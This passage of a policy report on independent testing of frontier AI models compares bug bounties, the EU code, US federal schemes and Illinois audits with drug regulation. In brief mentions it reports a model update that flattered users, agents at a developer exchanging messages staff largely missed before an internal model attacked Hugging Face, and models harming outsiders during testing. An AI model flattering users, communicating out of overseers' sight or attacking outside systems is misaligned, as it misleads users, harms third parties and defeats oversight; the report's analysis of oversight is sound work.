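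| Microsoft | AI bounty since 2023 | Flaws in its AI products |
| OpenAI | Bounty run by Bugcrowd since 2023 | Mainly security flaws in ChatGPT and its services for software developers |
| Anthropic | Invitation-only safety bounty since 2024, and a jailbreak programme since mid-2026 | Safety flaws in the first, and hacking-related jailbreaks in the second |

Most of these programmes reward the kind of flaw that software companies already know how to handle. A tester who steals data through ChatGPT has a good chance of being paid, but the bounty may not cover evidence that it gives biased or manipulative advice. Longpre and colleagues point out that content problems and misuse are often out of scope. They also cite Piao, Li and Woods (2026), who found that many AI vendors have no clearly defined way to report flaws.

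Legal protection has advanced less than rewards. The FLARE-AI paper's review of safe harbours names no AI developer that protects all good-faith safety research, though the paper calls such protection essential. A bounty can define acceptable testing, but this helps only people whose work falls within its scope. Developers could extend the same assurance to independent safety research without paying for it, but they could not exempt any tester from criminal law.

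## How current rules divide testing between the two stages

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to protect outside testers and respond to their findings. Governments have begun to set rules on both, and on who may test a model before release. The EU's code of practice has the most detailed rules and covers testing before and after a model goes on sale. The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements, while Illinois has passed a law that will require independent audits from 2028.

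### The EU's code of practice

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the EU's code of practice that applies to the most advanced models. Signing the code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, and it presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code assumed these duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

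Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment that includes tests by qualified, independent outsiders. It must give these testers suitable access to the model, which can include the version with the fewest safeguards, and adequate information, computing power and time, normally at least 20 business days.

A developer can skip outside testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model can be one that went through the full assessment or one that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025. The new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. A flagship model rarely qualifies, because it usually scores higher than its predecessors. A cheaper model or a modest update often could. The GPT-4o update that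 made the model flatter users might have qualified, since OpenAI knew of nothing dangerous in it.

A developer may also go ahead without outside testers if it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk, and explain its decision to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models.

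After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its reasoning text, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. If developers comply, these evaluators could measure some things that ordinary users can't. Models that count as similarly safe are exempt from this requirement too.

The code also bars developers from suing these evaluators or cutting off their access because of their testing or publications, provided the evaluators don't disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. Evaluators must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. This protection is close to the safe harbour that researchers asked for in 2024. But developers select the evaluators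 from applicants, so it does little for a hobbyist or an academic who tests a model without applying.

The developer itself judges whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, add safeguards and assess it again. The AI Office normally receives the report by the day the model goes on sale, and can accept the full version up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim one, so the Office has no power to approve models in advance. The developer must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

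The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. According to Mondaq, one set of questions covered independent evaluation and monitoring after release, and the Commission can run its own tests if the answers are inadequate. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their recent safety incidents.

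Nobody has yet shown publicly whether developers meet the code's standard. The short test periods on record, such as AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, mostly predate enforcement. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check them.

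### Executive Order 14409 and the CAISI agreements

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It asks agencies to design a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models", which are models whose hacking ability exceeds a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A participating developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

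The government therefore gets access earlier than the EU code requires, before even a limited release like the one Anthropic arranged for Mythos. The order sets a maximum of 30 days, or about 21 business days, while the code treats 20 business days as a reasonable amount of time. The order doesn't cover biological weapons, loss of control or any fault unrelated to hacking. Under its terms, nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

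The details are hard to judge because the government completed the scheme in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' September report, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told companies at a closed meeting on August 4 that open-weight models would be exempt. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) describe the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*.

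CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has separate agreements with developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced the first ones, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They provided for access to major new models before and after public release, and the institute planned to give the companies feedback on safety improvements. This division between the two stages is sensible, but the agreements were voluntary and the announcement set no minimum test period. CAISI can test open-weight models without an agreement, as it did with Kimi K3.

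### The White House Accord and Illinois's audits

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agrees to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour "during training and deployment", including whether they hack systems in unintended ways (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator is to assess it, and a committee of the board is to receive the reports.

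Unlike the executive order, the Accord explicitly covers training. However, the auditor assesses a company's controls and need not test any particular model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. They did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law later.

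Illinois has gone further than the other American states. Its governor signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. A large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor examines whether the developer complies with the Act and has adequate internal controls for doing so. Latham & Watkins (2026) put the revenue threshold for large developers at $500 million a year.

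Laws in California, New York and Illinois all require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to DLA Piper (2026), they also require reports on catastrophic risks and critical incidents. Cooley (2026) notes that the California and New York laws do not require independent audits.

The Illinois law doesn't require outside testing before a model's release. By the day of deployment, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Some companies might invite evaluators to avoid the embarrassment of that disclosure. Latham & Watkins report penalties of at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the larger penalty is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company that must have an audit.

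### The five arrangements compared

| | EU code | Order 14409 | CAISI agreements | White House Accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Before release and afterwards | Before release to trusted partners | Before and after release | Training and deployment | Every year from 2028 |
| Who tests | Outsiders the developer appoints | Federal agencies | CAISI | An outside auditor or evaluator working with the company | An auditor the company hires |
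| What they examine | The model, including its least guarded version where appropriate | Models above a classified hacking threshold | Major new models | The company's controls | The company's compliance |
| Binding | Voluntary, but tied to a binding law | No | No | No | Yes |
| After a bad result | Developer must restrict, withdraw or repair the model | No set consequence | Feedback to the developer | Company must fix the problem, with board oversight | Fines for breaking the Act |
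| Open weights | Same duty to test | Reportedly exempt | CAISI can test them without an agreement | No separate terms | Audit depends on the developer's size |

### What no rule covers

None of these arrangements lets an official refuse permission for a release because the model did badly in an independent test. The EU can order changes to a model or remove it from the market, but only after it has been released there. The US executive order rejects compulsory approval, but ten days after Trump signed it, the government used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 offline. A company can therefore follow every published procedure and still lose a product after launch, with no formal way to settle the government's doubts beforehand.

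No rule requires outsiders to test a model that stays inside the company. Signatories to the EU code must run lighter tests throughout development, at points defined by measures such as time or computing power, but can do so without outsiders. The full assessment comes before a model goes on the market, and the research model behind the Hugging Face attack was never going to be put on the market.

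The Accord comes closest to covering that attack, because it calls for an outside check on whether a company's monitoring works. The Illinois framework must also address the risks of internal use (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), so auditors there can check whether a company followed its own rules on this. Neither requires an outsider to measure what an internal model can do, although the assessors embedded at OpenAI may do some of that by agreement.

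Ordinary faults mostly fall outside the rules as well. The EU code requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation. It also suggests considering intimate images made without consent, but a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced abilities. Grok's image editing probably would not have qualified, since much less advanced software can undress people in photographs. Other EU laws deal with that harm, but none of the five arrangements would clearly have required an outsider to look for it before launch.

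The most serious gap in the American arrangements is that the executive order's scheme reportedly exempts open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. The exemption may make little practical difference for Chinese developers, who could ignore a voluntary American scheme anyway. It matters more for American companies that publish weights, because the government could have asked them to take part.

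The rules contain little about what happens to a finding. Signatories to the EU code must tell the AI Office whether and how outside evaluators' work affected the decision to release a model. The public may see only a summary, so such a rule would not necessarily improve the Belfer Center's count of public responses.

### Testing at intervals, auditing companies and paying evaluators

One proposal is to test models at set points during development and use, regardless of their release dates. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the later adjustment of a trained model. The EU code allows similar triggers for its lighter tests. Testing at set points would catch dangerous abilities during training and improvements after launch,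 when a developer adds tools or gives the model more time to work.

A second proposal, periodic audits of companies, would cover the systems that all of a developer's models share, such as security and monitoring. METR's Frontier Risk Report is already an audit of this kind, and Illinois will make such audits compulsory. Annual audits free evaluators from launch deadlines but leave long gaps. The first known message between OpenAI's agents came on May 12, 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face began 60 days later. An audit on a random day each year would have had about a 16% chance of falling in that period, and one every three months about a 66% chance. The auditors would also have had to notice the messages, which OpenAI's own staff largely failed to do.

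Audits therefore suit persistent weaknesses, such as a class of tests that nobody monitors, better than events that develop over a few weeks. They also can't replace tests of a particular model. A company might follow its safety framework perfectly and still release a model with a serious jailbreak, especially if the framework didn't require the right test. An auditor in Illinois will mainly check compliance with the Act, so the audit will be only as demanding as the company's own framework.

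Under both approaches, the company chooses the evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on October 21, 2026, describes a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The developer should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them. The AI Office discussed the plan with experts from 19 organisations in July and warned that its views may change.

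Scoring would make it harder for a company to appoint a friendly but weak evaluator. Scoring alone wouldn't provide funding for a better one or end evaluators' dependence on developers for access.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes publicly funded assessors for the American scheme. The NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The Federation wants the Defense Department to bring in research centres already funded by the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose contracts restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

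This would deal well with financial dependence on developers, but the centres already work closely with the agencies whose decisions they would check, so they would be less independent of the Pentagon than of OpenAI or Anthropic. Their findings might also stay classified and so be unavailable to unaffiliated researchers. Developers could instead pay a levy into a common fund, which a public body would use to choose and pay evaluators. Illinois already charges large developers to support the administration of its law, according to Cooley, so a levy would not be entirely new.

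### The costs of compulsory testing before release

Delay is the most common objection to testing before release. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft of the executive order gave the government 90 days for its review, and that Trump abandoned that draft before signing the version with 30. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued in August that a regulatory regime would choke growth and "be obsolete 48 hours after" it finished the process. Delay also harms safety, because security staff can't use a model to repair software while they wait for it.

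Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on a simple comparison. If a model does b worth of good per day, a test that delays it by d days costs roughly b × d. If the test has a probability q of preventing a harm of size H, it prevents q × H on average, so it pays when:

q × H > b × d

For most updates, H is small and reversible, and a long test would waste time. H is much larger for a model that can plan attacks, and larger still if the developer publishes the weights. A developer can reduce d by letting outsiders test a near-final version while it finishes its own checks, though the final version may differ. It can also reduce the burden on defenders by giving them early access, which is the purpose of the trusted partners in the American scheme.

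Skipping a longer test can also cause delay later. Anthropic released Fable 5 before AISI had finished testing it, and customers then lost the model for 19 days. The EU code's 20 business days equal 28 calendar days, so the withdrawal lasted about two-thirds as long as a full test would have. Even with more time, AISI might not have found Amazon's flaw, but the government and Anthropic could have argued about the safeguards before customers depended on the model.

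Qualified evaluators are scarce, and a rule that applies to many companies could take up all their time. Suppose ten companies each release four major models a year, and a separate team spends four weeks on each of the code's four named risks. That makes 160 evaluations and 640 weeks of work, which would require about 14 full-time teams. This looks achievable, since the Commission found 20 organisations with relevant experience for its workshop. But the code's drafters warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. Two hundred models a year would require about 70 teams, and the quality of the work would probably suffer long before demand reached that level.

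The usual answer to the shortage of good evaluators is to reserve full tests for models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors, as the EU code does. A rule that guarantees demand for testing might also encourage more people to train as evaluators. In the meantime, it could force companies to compete for the few good teams, and the exception for developers that can't find one would become more important. Because a developer could be tempted to search half-heartedly, the code requires it to start looking early and to explain why it didn't find a team.

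Deciding who should choose the tester is harder. If the government chooses, officials could use safety tests to punish a company they dislike or favour another. The Fable 5 order made this worry more credible because Anthropic was already at odds with the administration. If the developer chooses, the tester has a reason to be lenient. Published criteria, separate bodies for setting and applying the standard, and a right of appeal would reduce both risks. The current US scheme keeps its threshold classified, which protects sensitive information about hacking but prevents outsiders from checking whether agencies treat companies equally.

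Even a careful test can reassure people too much. Customers may read "independently tested" as "safe", even if the testers spent only a week on one risk. METR included such a warning in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A compulsory test might create more false confidence than a voluntary one because it would look like official approval. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring a safety margin for test errors and later improvements in the model. Evaluators can also publish which risks they tested, for how long and on which version. The risk of false assurance is a good reason to keep testing after release and to describe early tests honestly, but skipping early tests doesn't make a model safer.

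### How drug regulation combines the two stages

Drug regulators have long required checks both before and after release. In the United States, a company typically tries a new drug on 20 to 100 people, then on up to several hundred, and then on 300 to 3,000. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results and can refuse approval. Once the drug is on sale, the company must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, and the FDA can require further studies and stronger warnings.

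*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, a 2017 paper by Downing, Shah and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA, measured how much the trials miss. The study covered 222 new drugs, followed for a median of 11.7 years. For 71 of them, or 32%, a safety problem led to a withdrawal, a new warning of the most serious kind, or a public safety notice from the FDA. The first such event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

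The formula for rare flaws explains much of this. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of including a case. If a million people take the drug after approval, about 100 will be harmed. No practical trial would find every effect this rare.

Most of the 123 safety events in the study led to warnings, and only three drugs left the market. This suggests that the trials had already stopped many of the worst drugs, but the study can't prove it because it didn't count drugs that failed in trials. The trials and the later monitoring found different problems. Giving up the trials would have exposed the public to the common, serious side effects that a few hundred volunteers are enough to reveal.

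The comparison also shows that testing before release can be useful without being entirely independent. Drug companies usually pay for and run their own trials, and the independent check comes from the FDA, which can examine data on individual patients and refuse approval. The EU's AI Office receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation and can ask for more. The office can't block a launch, so it relies more on outside evaluators doing their work well.

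AI differs from medicine in ways that both strengthen and weaken the case for early tests. A drug's chemical makeup stays the same for years, so doctors have time to learn about it. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. A flaw that took four years to emerge would appear long after the model had been replaced. Early testing also takes far less time than a clinical trial, because a developer can run thousands of tests on a model in parallel within days. But a developer can also repair a closed model for everyone overnight, whereas a new warning on a drug works only if doctors and patients act on it.

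Misuse makes the statistics less reliable for AI. A side effect's rate in a large drug trial is a fair guide to its rate in the population because patients don't usually search for the most harmful dose. Attackers search for a model's weaknesses and share what they find, so a jailbreak that no tester found in 3,000 attempts might work for everyone the day after someone publishes it. Model abilities are also harder to measure than a patient's blood pressure or survival, as METR's widely differing estimates for Sol showed.

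Drugs mostly endanger the people who take them, and they do no harm to the public while the company is still deciding whether to sell them, but AI models have already harmed outsiders during testing. A closer comparison for that danger is a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses, where regulators address containment long before there is a product to approve. Medicine also has no good equivalent to open weights. A manufacturer can stop producing a drug and recall the remaining stock, but anyone with a copy of K2.6's weights can make as many more as they like.
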